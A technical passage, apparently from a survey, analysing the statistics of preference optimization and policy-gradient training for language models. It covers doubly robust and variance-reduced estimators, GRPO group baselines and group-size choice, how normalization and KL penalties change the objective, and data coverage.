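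The missing factors of ε weaken the case for DRPO. In the appendix, PPO's reward error e_r is multiplied by 1/√ε, and DRPO's product e_ref · e_r is multiplied by 1/ε. If ratios can reach 100 (ε = 0.01), these terms become 10 e_r and 100 e_ref · e_r, so DRPO's term is smaller only if e_ref is below 0.1. DRPO's √(v/n) term is also more than 100 times PPO's, because PPO uses no importance weights.

The reference error in DPO's bound can also be misleading, because with an unrestricted class DPO recovers the true reward differences whichever reference policy its loss contains. By the exponential formula, as β goes to zero the learned policy then gives all its probability to the best response, provided π̂_ref gives that response some probability. Xu and colleagues state that a fixed error in the reference policy leaves DPO with a gap that never disappears, but such a gap would have to come from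 a restriction on the class.

A small gap in total preference can correspond to a large gap in reward. Converting a bound on the first into a bound on the second requires dividing by the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the range of possible reward differences. For differences of up to 5, the slope can be as low as 0.0066, so the bound on reward may be 150 times the bound on total preference.

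### Importance ratios for long responses

The bounded-ratio assumption is very demanding for whole responses. *PORT* (2026), a paper on weighting individual tokens in preference training, writes the log-ratio of a response as the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. The response's ratio is therefore the product of the token ratios, so small changes in them compound quickly.

| Average ratio per token | Ratio for 24 tokens | Ratio for 128 tokens |
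|---|---|---|
| 1.007 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1.05 | 3.2 | 515 |
| 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.0014 |

When some weights are large, most labels contribute almost nothing to the estimate. Suppose the per-token log-ratios are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. For responses of 128 tokens, 10,000 weighted labels are then worth about as much as 2,800 labels on responses from π. They are worth about 60 if the standard deviation is 0.2, and less than one if it is 0.3.

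The theorem for expected reward also assumes that the class contains π\*, the policy that always gives the best response. The reference policy must give the best response to every prompt a probability of at least ε for the ratio of π\* to the reference policy to stay below 1/ε. The DPO bound requires every response to have at least this probability, so it is useless for whole texts, as are the bounds for treatment rules.

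In training, Xu and colleagues clip the ratios to between 0.04 and 2.5 and limit responses to 128 tokens. A 128-token response reaches the upper limit when its tokens become 0.7% more likely on average. Clipping keeps the variance low but removes much of the correction. In the example, it cuts the helpful response's weight from 5 to 2.5, which has about the same effect as using the wrong reference policy. With the 50% preference model, the estimate would be 0.59 instead of 0.685, even though the reference policy is right. Double robustness therefore holds only approximately once clipping affects many responses, and the method relies more on ĝ. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that clipping only partly solves the variance problem when the two policies differ a lot.

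### Tests of the doubly robust estimate

Xu and colleagues first tested the estimate on film reviews from IMDb. They fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter model to use as the reference policy and simulated the labels with a sentiment classifier, much as Ye and colleagues did. They then trained a policy with DPO and estimated its total preference, which was 0.681 in a large simulation. The wrong preference model returned random numbers between 0 and 1, and the wrong reference policy was the model before fine-tuning.

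Over 500 repetitions, the estimate had almost no error at 1,500 labels when both models were right. With one model wrong, the error was larger but still fell substantially. With both wrong, it barely fell beyond 800 labels. The next table gives the root-mean-square errors when the test was also run with a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Models | 500 labels | 2,000 labels | 3,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
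| Both right | 0.047 | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Wrong preference model | 0.158 | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| Wrong reference policy | 0.259 | 0.116 | 0.092 |
| Both wrong | 0.515 | 0.208 | 0.214 |

The ranking at 3,000 labels matches the theory, but the error with the wrong preference model does not. It should keep falling towards zero, yet it stays at 0.129 between 2,000 and 3,000 labels. A lasting bias of about 0.12 would explain most of that error. Clipping is a likely cause, since the tests limited ratios to 100 when the reference policy was right, and clipped weights can't fully correct a wrong preference model.

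The DRPO experiments trained policies on two public datasets of human comparisons. TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts, and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) contains replies in conversations with an assistant. The policies had 1 billion parameters for TL;DR and 1.5 billion for HH. GPT-4o-mini judged pairs of responses in random order. One version of DRPO used a Bradley–Terry preference model, and the other used a more general model that allows cyclic preferences.

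On TL;DR, both versions of DRPO clearly beat DPO and PPO. The reference policy for TL;DR was a public model trained on a filtered version of the dataset, so it probably differed from the policies that wrote the recorded summaries. On HH, the version with the general preference model did best. The Bradley–Terry version won 57% of its comparisons with PPO and did about as well as DPO. The researchers tuned PPO's settings but did little tuning of DRPO's, which makes DRPO's advantage more convincing.

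These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the correction. DRPO with a Bradley–Terry model uses the same reward model as PPO, but it maximizes a win probability, which can't exceed 1, whereas PPO maximizes the raw score. That difference alone could make DRPO less prone to over-optimization. DRPO also has an advantage over DPO because it generates new responses during training. Comparing DRPO with a version that uses only the direct estimate would show how much the correction adds.

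### A correction to the training loss

Ye and colleagues apply a similar correction to the loss function. Their method, variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), can modify how DPO or a separate reward model is trained. It uses an auxiliary preference model p_η, which the trainer fits first. This model can be larger than the main one or allow preferences that no reward function can explain.

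Write ℓ(pair, Z; θ) for the usual loss on a labelled pair. Write ℓ_η(pair; θ) for the predicted loss, which is the average loss if p_η gave the correct label probabilities. The new loss is the average over the data of

ℓ(labelled pair, Z; θ) − ℓ_η(labelled pair; θ) + E[ ℓ_η(fresh pair; θ) ].

A fresh pair is two new responses to the same prompt, sampled from the reference policy. Nobody has to label these pairs, so the trainer can generate as many as the computing budget allows.

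With the logistic loss, the gradient update on a labelled pair is proportional to Z − p_η, the difference between the actual label and the auxiliary model's prediction. On a fresh pair, it is proportional to p_η − p_θ, where p_θ is the main model's predicted probability. The fresh pairs therefore train the main model to match the auxiliary model's predictions, and the labels correct the errors in those predictions.

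If the reference policy is right, labelled and fresh pairs have the same distribution, and the two predicted losses cancel on average. VRPO then has the same pseudo-true parameter θ̄ as the original method, even if p_η is wrong. If only p_η is right, the actual and predicted losses on the labelled pairs cancel instead, leaving the loss under the true preferences on pairs from the wrong reference policy. For a correctly specified model, the same parameter minimizes this loss for any mixture of pairs. This isn't true for a misspecified model, as the three-response class showed for DPO. Ye and colleagues therefore prove double robustness only for correctly specified models.

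VRPO doesn't weight whole responses by π/π_ref, so it avoids DRPO's exploding ratios. But it keeps DPO's target, θ̄, so if θ̄ is a poor policy, VRPO approaches the same policy with less noise.

### How much variance the correction removes

The gradient on a labelled pair varies for three reasons: the label is random, different pairs of responses have different average gradients, and so do different prompts. The correction removes the variation between pairs of responses to the same prompt. Let H be this part of the variance and A the curvature of the expected loss, both at θ̄. Ye and colleagues prove that

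Var(θ̂) − Var(θ̃) = (1/n) A⁻¹ H A⁻¹ + remainders,

where θ̂ is the original estimator and θ̃ the corrected one. One remainder shrinks like n^(−3/2), and the other is proportional to the squared error of p_η divided by n. If p_η doesn't improve as the data grow, this second remainder shrinks no faster than the gain, and the theorem no longer guarantees a reduction.

Even a perfect auxiliary model gives no gain in two cases. If the reference policy always gives the same response to a prompt, there is only one possible pair, so nothing varies between pairs. If the main model is correctly specified, its average gradient at θ̄ is zero on every pair, so H is zero. The variance theorem is therefore useful only when the main model is misspecified, whereas the double robustness theorem assumes correct specification.

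With unlimited fresh pairs, the corrected gradient replaces the main model's prediction errors on labelled pairs with the auxiliary model's. By the formula, this lowers the variance if the auxiliary model's errors cause less variation between pairs than the main model's, and raises it if they cause more. With k fresh pairs per label and a perfect auxiliary model, the correction removes H but adds back H/k. The table applies this to DPO with β = 2 in the three-response class, where a uniform reference policy draws both responses and θ̄ is −0.21.

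| Training loss | Variance of the gradient per label |
|---|---|
| DPO | 1.14 |
| VRPO, perfect auxiliary model, unlimited fresh pairs | 0.97 |
| VRPO, perfect auxiliary model, ten fresh pairs | 0.98 |
| VRPO, perfect auxiliary model, one fresh pair | 1.14 |
| VRPO, auxiliary model that always gives 50%, unlimited fresh pairs | 1.26 |

The best version reduces the variance by 15%, because the remaining variance comes from the labels. With only one newly sampled pair of responses per label, there is no reduction. Ye and colleagues describe approximating the expectation by sampling a pair of responses for each prompt. If they used each prompt only once, they would see no improvement, according to the variance formula. Sampling a new pair on every pass over the data would recover part of the reduction.

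In an earlier paper, *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024) start from texts that each have one reader's numerical response, such as a rating. Their doubly robust estimate of a model's value weights the difference between each rating and its prediction, then adds weighted predictions for newly generated texts. The estimate is unbiased if either the weights or the predictions are correct. They show that it has lower variance than importance weighting alone if the generated texts greatly outnumber the rated ones and the predictions are informative.

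Lin and colleagues' results fit these conditions. They tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to produce less hateful comments and, separately, more persuasive texts about the Hong Kong protests, with GPT-4 as the judge. For hateful comments, which are easy to recognize, the doubly robust method beat a method that relied only on predicted ratings. It also seemed to beat importance weighting alone, though the difference was not quite significant. For the Hong Kong texts, where ratings were hard to predict, importance weighting alone did better. When they trained the prediction model on ratings with the sign reversed, the prediction-only method became much worse but the doubly robust one did not.

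### From lower variance to lower regret

Ye and colleagues use the earlier formula for regret, half the trace of curvature times variance, to show that lower variance gives lower regret. Their printed theorem omits the factor of ½, although the proof in the supplement includes it. The omission doubles the stated difference in regret between the estimators but doesn't change which one has the lower regret.

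The theorem also depends on the earlier assumption that θ̄ maximizes J. The supplement has "minimizer", which must be a mistake, because the proof uses θ̄ as the maximizer. The assumption removes the main danger of misspecification, since θ̄ then equals θ\* and the fixed term R(θ̄) is only the approximation gap. In the three-response class, θ̄ is −0.21 and θ\* is −1, so the theorem doesn't apply.

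Without the assumption, lower variance can raise regret. Here, with 1,000 labels, a perfect correction reduces the standard deviation of the estimate from 0.029 to 0.027 but raises the average regret by about 0.00003, after accounting for the small biases of both estimators. This increase is negligible compared with the 0.34 that comes from estimating θ̄ instead of θ\*.

### Tests of the corrected loss

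In the film-review simulation, Ye and colleagues used a policy with half a billion parameters. The reward was the classifier's probability that a review was positive. The best result, 0.95, came from VRPO with both models correct. VRPO reached between 0.8 and 0.95 when only one was correct, and less than 0.8 when both were wrong. The wrong preference model reversed every probability, which is a harsher test than random guesses.

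The researchers also built an auxiliary model from DPO's fitted rewards, and VRPO still earned a higher reward than DPO. The variance theorem is unlikely to explain this. If DPO has fully minimized its loss on the same data with the same β, the gradient of the corrected loss is also zero at DPO's solution. The labelled part is zero because DPO is at its minimum, and the fresh part is zero because p_η equals p_θ. Label noise also limits the possible gain. Rewards between 0 and 1 give preference probabilities between 27% and 73%, so the variance of a label is at least 0.197. A fitted probability that is wrong by 0.2 adds only 0.04 to that variance. The difference may instead come from how training proceeds. With β = 0.1, DPO stayed close to the reference policy, so the researchers added runs with β = 0.05 and 0.02. VRPO still earned more reward at similar KL divergences.

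The HH experiment compared VRPO with several variants of DPO, again with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. VRPO used a general preference model and the hinge loss, which is zero once the fitted reward difference is large enough. The table shows how often VRPO won at sampling temperature 0, where the policy always picks the most likely token, and at temperature 1, where it samples from its full distribution.

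| Opponent | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 79% | 78% |
| DPO with hinge loss | 83% | 81% |
| Robust DPO, which allows for flipped labels | 72% | 59% |
| Distributionally robust DPO | 64% | 53% |

VRPO beat DPO 78% to 81% of the time across the five temperatures tested. The hinge loss doesn't explain this, because DPO with the hinge loss lost to ordinary DPO. The correction must be responsible, but it may not work by reducing variance. The fresh pairs also pass on what the auxiliary model has learned, including preferences that a Bradley–Terry model can't express. In addition, other models generated the HH responses, and the researchers fine-tuned the reference policy on those responses. Any mismatch between the policy's distribution and that of the HH responses prevents the predicted losses from cancelling exactly and so shifts θ̄. A win rate from one trained policy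 can't show whether VRPO's results vary less, but repeating the training on many samples of labels would.

The judge may also favour detailed answers. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, VRPO won 93.8% of comparisons with the reference policy, and distributionally robust DPO won 90.9%. Adjusting for response length changed the figures to 93.0% and 92.2%, which cut VRPO's lead from 2.9 percentage points to 0.8. In one HH example, a user corrects the assistant about Facebook's new name. GPT-4o-mini preferred VRPO's longer reply for its background information, although it wrongly explains "Meta" as the Greek word for "metamorphosis".

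The correction also helped when the researchers used it to fit a separate reward model on HH. PPO with the corrected reward model beat ordinary PPO 58% to 64% of the time at four temperatures but narrowly lost at temperature 0, where it won 48% of the time.

On TL;DR, VRPO beat both DPO and the reference policy, but by much less than on HH. Ye and colleagues attribute the smaller margins to the reference policy, the same public model that Xu and colleagues used. With that model, DRPO clearly beat DPO. This difference is consistent with the theory. A good preference model can protect DRPO from a wrong reference policy even when the policy class is too small, whereas it protects VRPO only when the main model is correctly specified. But DRPO also trains on new responses from the current policy, which could also explain the difference, and neither paper compares the two methods directly.

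## Policy gradients from groups of scored responses

When a reward model or an automatic checker can score any response, a trainer doesn't need comparisons and can try to raise J directly. At each step, the current policy generates G responses to each of B prompts, the scorer rates them, and the trainer moves θ in the direction that should raise the expected score. GRPO, which DeepSeek developed to train models on mathematical problems, works this way. Because GRPO tries to maximize J, its target is θ\*, whereas DPO's target is θ̄. Zhou and colleagues analyse a simplified version of GRPO and bound its in-class regret. In their analysis, J is the expected score, so a reward model's errors would add to that regret.

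### The gradient and its baseline

For a single prompt, J(θ) is the sum of π_θ(y) r(y) over all possible responses. Nobody can compute that sum for a language model, but the identity ∇π = π ∇log π turns its gradient into an average:

g(θ) = Σ_y r(y) ∇π_θ(y) = E[ r(y) s(y) ], where s(y) = ∇log π_θ(y).

The trainer can therefore sample responses and average r(y)s(y). This is the REINFORCE algorithm of 1992. Its estimate is correct on average but very noisy. For example, if all scores lie between 9 and 10, every sample pushes the policy strongly towards making that response more likely, and the noise hides the effect of the small differences between scores.

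Subtracting a baseline b from each score reduces the noise. It doesn't change the average, because

E[s(y)] = Σ_y π_θ(y) ∇log π_θ(y) = ∇ Σ_y π_θ(y) = ∇1 = 0,

so E[(r − b)s] = E[rs]. The baseline may depend on the prompt or on other responses, but not on the response whose score it adjusts.

Zhou and colleagues compare three baselines: zero, the mean score of the other G − 1 responses in the group, and the true expected score of the current policy on that prompt. The true expected score is unknown, so PPO trains a second network to approximate it, which takes a lot of compute for long reasoning tasks. GRPO instead estimates it from the group's scores.

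In the three-response class at θ = 0, each response has probability 1/3. The rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and the values of s are 1, −1 and 0. The expected score is therefore 1, and the true gradient is −0.33. The policy might, for example, sample four responses that score 2, 1, 0 and 2.

| Response | Score | s | Score minus mean of the others | Score minus true expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
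| First | 1 | 1 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | −1.67 | −1 |
| Second | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying by s and averaging gives a gradient estimate of −0.75 with no baseline, −0.58 with the mean of the others and −0.50 with the true expected score. Over many groups of four, all three average −0.33, but their mean squared errors differ:

| Group size | No baseline | Mean of the others | True expected score |
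|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.389 | 0.102 | 0.056 |
| 8 | 0.194 | 0.038 | 0.028 |
| 64 | 0.024 | 0.0036 | 0.0035 |

The original GRPO subtracts the mean of the whole group, including the response's own score. In the example this gives −0.44, three quarters of −0.58. On average, the gradient estimate is then (G − 1)/G times the true gradient, as *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) points out. For a fixed G, this has the same effect as a slightly lower learning rate.

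Zhou and colleagues also prove that no baseline that depends only on the prompt has a lower error than the group mean once G is large. The proof assumes that the squared length of s is uncorrelated with the score. The example violates this assumption because the third response has both the lowest score and s = 0. A baseline of 1.5 would give a variance per response of 0.06, compared with 0.22 when the baseline is the true expected score. Language models may also violate the assumption, since s is a sum over tokens and tends to be larger for long responses, which may score differently from short ones.

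A baseline can affect learning beyond its effect on gradient variance. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) compared baselines with identical gradient variance and found different learning curves. With a low baseline, most sampled responses score above it, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat them and may stop exploring. For natural-gradient steps, the paper proves that the baseline with the lowest variance can lead to a suboptimal policy, while some higher baselines guarantee an optimal one. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) likewise attributes much of the benefit of a baseline to less aggressive updates. The regret bounds below omit this effect because they depend on the baseline only through the gradient error.

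### An average over pairs

The group estimate has a second form that makes its error easy to analyse. Zhou and colleagues show that it equals the average, over all pairs of responses in the group, of

½ (s_i − s_j)(r_i − r_j).

In the example, the six pairs contribute −1, −1, 0, 0.5, −1 and −1, which average −0.58 as before. This kind of average is a U-statistic, and Wassily Hoeffding's 1948 decomposition splits it into three uncorrelated parts. The first is the true gradient. The second is the error the estimate would have if its baseline were the true expected score. The third is the error added by estimating that expected score from the other responses. This third part is an average over G(G − 1)/2 uncorrelated pair terms, so its variance falls roughly as 1/G², while the variance of the second part falls only as 1/G.

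With B prompts, the mean squared error of the gradient is

c₁/B + c₂/(BG) + c₃/(BG(G − 1)).

Here c₁ measures how much the true gradient varies between prompts, and c₂ is the within-prompt variance of the product of s and the difference between the score and its expected value. The constant c₃ is the average of E‖s‖² times the variance of the scores, plus the squared length of the prompt's gradient. With the true baseline, only the first two terms appear. Zhou and colleagues bounded the third term by a multiple of 1/(BG²), and Gong and colleagues derived the exact expression. In the three-response example, c₁ is zero because there is only one prompt, c₂ is 2/9 and c₃ is 5/9.

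To test the result, Zhou and colleagues wrote 500 arithmetic problems and scored each answer 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. They measured the gradient error for three versions of a half-billion-parameter model: untuned, instruction-tuned, and instruction-tuned with worked examples in the prompt. In all three, the error was largest with no baseline. The group mean came close to the true baseline at G = 8 and was almost indistinguishable from it at G = 32 and 64.

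Measurements by Gong and colleagues help explain why eight responses are enough. On five sets of reasoning problems, c₃ was between 0.91 and 1.01 times c₂, so the third term is about 1/(G − 1) of the second. That is 33% at G = 4, 14% at G = 8 and less than 2% at G = 64.

A group whose scores are all equal gives a gradient estimate of zero. If the model solves a prompt with probability p, this happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, as *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) notes. For p = 0.01 that is 92% of groups of 8 and 53% of groups of 64, and for p = 0 it is every group of any size. The error formula already accounts for these groups, but their frequency shows how little the model learns from very hard prompts.

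### From gradient error to in-class regret

Zhou and colleagues turn gradient error into regret with two assumptions about the shape of J. The first is smoothness: the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. The second is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which requires that for some μ > 0 and every θ in Θ,

‖g(θ)‖² ≥ 2μ [ J(θ\*) − J(θ) ].

A policy with high regret must therefore have a steep slope. Write ĝ for the estimated gradient, M for the largest mean squared error it has at any θ, and η for the step size. The argument has three steps:

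1. By smoothness, the update raises J by at least η gᵀĝ − ½Lη²‖ĝ‖².
2. Since ĝ averages to g and ‖ĝ‖² averages at most ‖g‖² + M, the expected rise is at least (η − ½Lη²)‖g‖² − ½Lη²M.
3. By the PL condition, ‖g‖² is at least 2μ times the current regret.

Together these give

expected new regret ≤ (1 − 2μη + μLη²) · current regret + ½Lη²M.

Each update removes a fixed share of the regret, and gradient noise adds some back. With a constant step size η, the bound on regret converges to LηM / (2μ(2 − Lη)). If L = 1, μ = 0.1, η = 0.1 and M = 0.5, each step removes 1.9% of the regret and the bound converges to 0.13. Halving the gradient error M would halve this limit.

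The trainer can remove the floor by using a step size of β/i at step i. After n steps the bound is about Lβ²M / ((4μβ − 2)n), or c/n if that is larger, where c doesn't depend on M. Lowering M with better gradients therefore tightens the bound only until it reaches c/n.

### How many responses per prompt

Generating responses takes most of the computing time. Suppose the trainer can afford N = BG responses per step. More responses per prompt then mean fewer prompts, and N times the gradient error is

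c₁G + c₂ + c₃/(G − 1).

The first term grows with G because larger groups leave fewer prompts, which represent the prompt distribution less well. The last term shrinks because larger groups give better baselines. Setting the derivative to zero gives c₁ = c₃/(G − 1)², so the best group size is 1 + √(c₃/c₁). Zhou and colleagues replace G − 1 with G in their bound and get √(c₃/c₁). Neither formula depends on N. With decreasing step sizes, the best G doesn't depend on the number of steps either, so the same G is best for a fixed total budget.

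Zhou and colleagues call this best group size universal because it depends only on the data and the model. But they define c₁ and c₃ as the largest values over all parameters, so both are constant during training by definition. Gong and colleagues measured the gradient error at four points during training and found that the best G tended to be larger in early steps than in later ones.

The first test of the rule used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Zhou and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,024 responses per step, with group sizes G from 4 to 128 and five runs per size. G = 32 had the highest average accuracy at every checkpoint from step 300 to step 800, though G = 16 was very close at two of them. A different size was best at step 200. Most of the differences were not statistically significant.

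They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, a harder dataset, with one run for each setting. The best group size G was 64 with 1,024 or 2,048 responses per step, and 128 with 4,096. These results look mostly like noise. With 1,024 responses, accuracy went from 76.8% at G = 4 to 74.9%, 77.5%, 76.3%, 78.2% and 77.4% as G doubled, whereas the theory predicts a single peak. The best accuracy with 4,096 responses, 77.6%, was also lower than the best with 1,024.

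The finite number of training prompts can't explain why the best G shifted, though the authors suspect it does. Drawing prompts without repeats reduces the gradient error by about c₁/m for m prompts, but this reduction is the same for every G.

On GSM8K, with a model of the same size, Gong and colleagues estimated c₃/c₁ at 291, which gives a best G of about 18. For converting numbers between bases, the ratio was 7 and the best G was about 4. The table combines their ratios with the error formula and shows the average accuracy over five runs with 512 responses per step.

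| Group size | GSM8K: error relative to the minimum | GSM8K: accuracy | Base conversion: error relative to the minimum | Base conversion: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.73 | 78.7% | 1.20 | 68.8% |
| 4 | 1.19 | 79.3% | 1.00 | 70.2% |
| 8 | 1.04 | 79.1% | 1.20 | 68.9% |
| 16 | 1.00 | 79.1% | 1.74 | 67.2% |
| 32 | 1.02 | 79.0% | 2.88 | 62.7% |
| 64 | 1.10 | 78.8% | 5.20 | 61.0% |

On base conversion, the rule picks the best of these group sizes, and accuracy falls as the predicted error rises. On GSM8K, the error hardly changes between G = 8 and G = 64, so it isn't surprising that one experiment found 32 best and the other 4. The predicted errors are approximate because the ratios come from a single point in training and from the last four of the model's 28 blocks. Lower gradient error also doesn't always improve accuracy much. On GSM8K, G = 2 has 73% more error than the minimum but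 lost less than one point of accuracy.

Where the choice of group size matters, a trainer could estimate c₁ and c₃ during training. But c₁ is small, and an estimate close to zero would lead to enormous groups, so Gong and colleagues add a margin for uncertainty that keeps the groups smaller. Their method had the highest average accuracy on all four tasks they tested with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but it beat the best fixed size by only 0.2 to 0.9 points, about as much as results varied between runs. It made training take 7% to 10% longer, much less extra time than trying six group sizes would take.

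### The distribution of regret when the optimum is not unique

Zhou and colleagues show that n times the final regret approaches a weighted sum of squared normal variables when the step sizes are β/i.

Their two-parameter example, J(θ₁, θ₂) = −θ₁², shows where the weights come from. The gradient moves θ₁ back towards zero after each noisy step, but it is zero in the θ₂ direction, so θ₂ drifts with the noise. This drift doesn't affect the regret, which is θ₁². If β = 1 and the gradient estimate for θ₁ has variance v near the optimum, then √n · θ₁ approaches a normal distribution with variance v/3. The regret is therefore about v/(3n) times a squared standard normal variable. With v = 0.3 and n = 1,000, it averages 0.0001.

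In general there is one weight for each direction in which J curves downwards at the optimum, and the weights grow with the gradient noise in those directions. Using the group mean instead of the true baseline changes the weights by a term of order 1/G². For large G, the two methods therefore have nearly the same distribution of regret, which is a stronger result than showing that their upper bounds are similar.

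The theorem covers some redundant parameters but not all. It requires the set of best parameters to be convex, meaning that every point between two best parameters is also best. Neural networks usually violate this. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, leaves the policy unchanged, but halfway between the original and swapped parameters the two units are identical, which generally gives a worse policy. The theorem also requires the slope to be zero at the optimum, so it doesn't apply to the three-response class, where θ\* lies at the edge of the permitted range.

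### Small slopes far from the optimum

The PL condition implies that any parameter with zero gradient is optimal within the policy class. It rules out saddle points and poor local maxima by assumption, although a restricted policy class can easily have them.

The three-response class barely satisfies the condition. At θ = 1 the regret is 0.58 and the slope is −0.001, so μ can be at most about one millionth. The theorem for decreasing steps then requires β to be above 500,000. With a constant step size of 1, the bound guarantees that the regret halves only after about 450,000 steps, even without noise. Exact gradient ascent from θ = 0 reaches the best parameter in three steps if we stop it at the edge of the range. The bound is loose because μ must be small enough for the condition to hold at the worst point in Θ, even if training never goes near it.

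If the trainer allows θ to go up to 2, the condition fails completely. J has its minimum at θ = 1.005, where the slope is zero and the regret is 0.58. Starting from θ = 1.1, gradient ascent moves away from the best parameter and ends at θ = 2, with a regret of 0.52. More prompts or larger groups would reduce the noise but wouldn't change the direction of the ascent.

Small gradients are also common when a policy's outcome is nearly certain. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) considers models that can solve a task, give a fallback answer or make an error. It proves that if one of these outcomes has probability p, the gradient is at most K(1 − p) for some constant K, even when that outcome is an error. A model that makes an error 99.9% of the time therefore has a gradient of at most 0.001K. If the class contains a policy that nearly always succeeds, μ is at most about K²/2,000,000.

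Other work avoids the problem by changing the condition or the objective. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026) adds a reward for randomness to the objective and proves a version of the PL condition in which μ depends on θ. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (2026) obtains a single μ for a regularized objective by restricting the search to a smaller region.

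Without any such condition, the guarantee covers only the size of the gradient, so the policy found can still have high regret. Paczolay, Papini and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient*, report that REINFORCE needs on the order of ε⁻⁴ samples to find a point where the gradient's norm is at most ε. Methods that reuse information from earlier policies need on the order of ε⁻³. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore takes about 10,000 times as many samples with REINFORCE and about 1,000 times as many with these methods.

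### How normalization changes the target

The original GRPO also divides each group's adjusted scores by their standard deviation, makes several updates from one batch, and includes a KL penalty. The analysis so far leaves out all three. Dividing by the standard deviation changes what the algorithm maximizes.

Suppose a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let p be the probability that the policy solves a prompt. The expected score is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). For large groups, normalization therefore turns the gradient ∇p into

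∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇[ 2 arcsin √p ].

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that GRPO approximately maximizes the average of this function over prompts instead of the average success rate. They derive similar results for other ways of weighting responses. For example, training only on the correct responses approximately maximizes the average of log p. Designers usually justify such weights as a way to reduce variance, but the weights also determine the objective.

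Normalization multiplies a prompt's contribution to the plain gradient by 2 when p is 50% and by 10 when p is 1% or 99%. Relative to the plain gradient, it therefore gives more weight to prompts whose scores are less uncertain, although Zhou and colleagues say it favors those whose scores are more uncertain. The table compares policies on two equally common prompts.

| Success rates on the two prompts | Average success rate | Average of 2 arcsin √p |
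|---|---|---|
| 75% and 75% | 0.75 | 2.09 |
| 99% and 41% | 0.70 | 2.17 |
| 20% and 20% | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| 1% and 45% | 0.23 | 0.84 |

If a class contained only the first two policies, normalized training would choose the second and have an in-class regret of 0.05, no matter how many responses it sampled. If the class contained only the last two, it would choose the more even policy and have a regret of 0.03.

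Davis and Recht point out two cases in which normalization doesn't change the best policy. With a single prompt, raising the success rate p also raises arcsin √p. With several prompts, a class that can solve all of them perfectly has the same best policy under either objective. They say the effect is otherwise hard to predict, and they see no reason to prefer any transformation to the plain success rate. Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. The larger this constant, the closer the objective is to the plain success rate.

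The arcsine formula doesn't apply to a reward model's scores because they can take many values, but normalization causes the same problem. A prompt whose responses score 0.01, 0.02 and 0 has the same influence as one whose responses score 1, 2 and 0, although improving the second would raise J a hundred times more.

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained with normalized GRPO to predict the probability of partly random outcomes were extremely overconfident. Models were well calibrated when trained with PPO, with GRPO without normalization, or with the mean score of the other responses as a baseline.

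### Reused samples and the KL penalty

Making several updates from one batch saves computation, but after the first update the responses no longer come from the current policy. An exact correction would multiply the probability ratios of all the tokens in a response, which can produce enormous weights, as it did for DRPO. GRPO instead uses each token's own ratio, which introduces bias. Zhou and colleagues bound the squared bias by a term that grows with the square of both the step size and the number of updates per batch. The bound also depends on the minimum response probability, which made earlier bounds useless for long texts.

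For the full algorithm with correct-or-wrong scores, they state that θ converges to a maximizer of the average of 2 arcsin √p minus a multiple of KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref). The result requires the PL condition and success rates that stay away from 0 and 1. Its penalty doesn't match the one in the algorithm. The printed update adds κ(π_ref/π_θ − 1)s for each token, where κ is the weight of the penalty. For single-token responses, this term averages to −κ times the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which has the two policies in the opposite order.

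The order of the arguments in the KL penalty can change the best policy. In the earlier example of a plain and a helpful response, with a penalty weight of 1 and no normalization, the best policy gives the helpful response a probability of 0.40 under the usual KL penalty and 0.45 under the reversed one.

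## Data coverage, the KL penalty and how fast regret falls

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, and the reference policy always gives A. Every labelled pair then compares A with itself, and the labels are coin flips. If A has reward 1, B could have reward 0 or 2 and the data would look the same. A policy that gives B with probability q has a regret of q in the first case and 1 − q in the second, so in one of them its regret is at least 0.5, however many labels are collected. The regret has no upper limit if B's reward has none.

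The learner can still guarantee exactly the reference policy's performance by always giving A. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a general result of this kind, that no algorithm can guarantee a better result than the policy that collected the data if the best policy does things that never appear in the data. The problem arises in what Chen and colleagues call offline learning, which uses a fixed dataset. Online learning can try B because it keeps collecting data.

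### Coverage of one policy and of a class

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure how well the reference policy's responses cover a policy π by

C(π) = E[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ], with y from π.

A large C means poor coverage. If the reference policy gives B 1% of the time, a policy that always gives B has C = 100, one that always gives A has C = 1.01, and the reference policy itself has C = 1. Single-policy coverage means that C is moderate for the one policy the learner wants to match, while all-policy coverage means that it is moderate for every policy in the class.

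The coefficient matters because it limits how much a reward model's errors can grow when the policy changes. Let e(y) be the error in the fitted reward, after removing any shift that is the same for all responses to a prompt. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error on responses from π is at most

√C(π) · √E[ e(y)² ], with y from π_ref.

A root-mean-square error of 0.02 on the reference policy's responses therefore allows an error of 0.2 for the policy that always gives B.

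A learner that maximizes the fitted reward has a regret of at most the error on the comparison policy's responses plus the error on its own responses, as in the earlier bound of twice the largest error. A guarantee made before the learner chooses its policy therefore has to use the largest C in the class.

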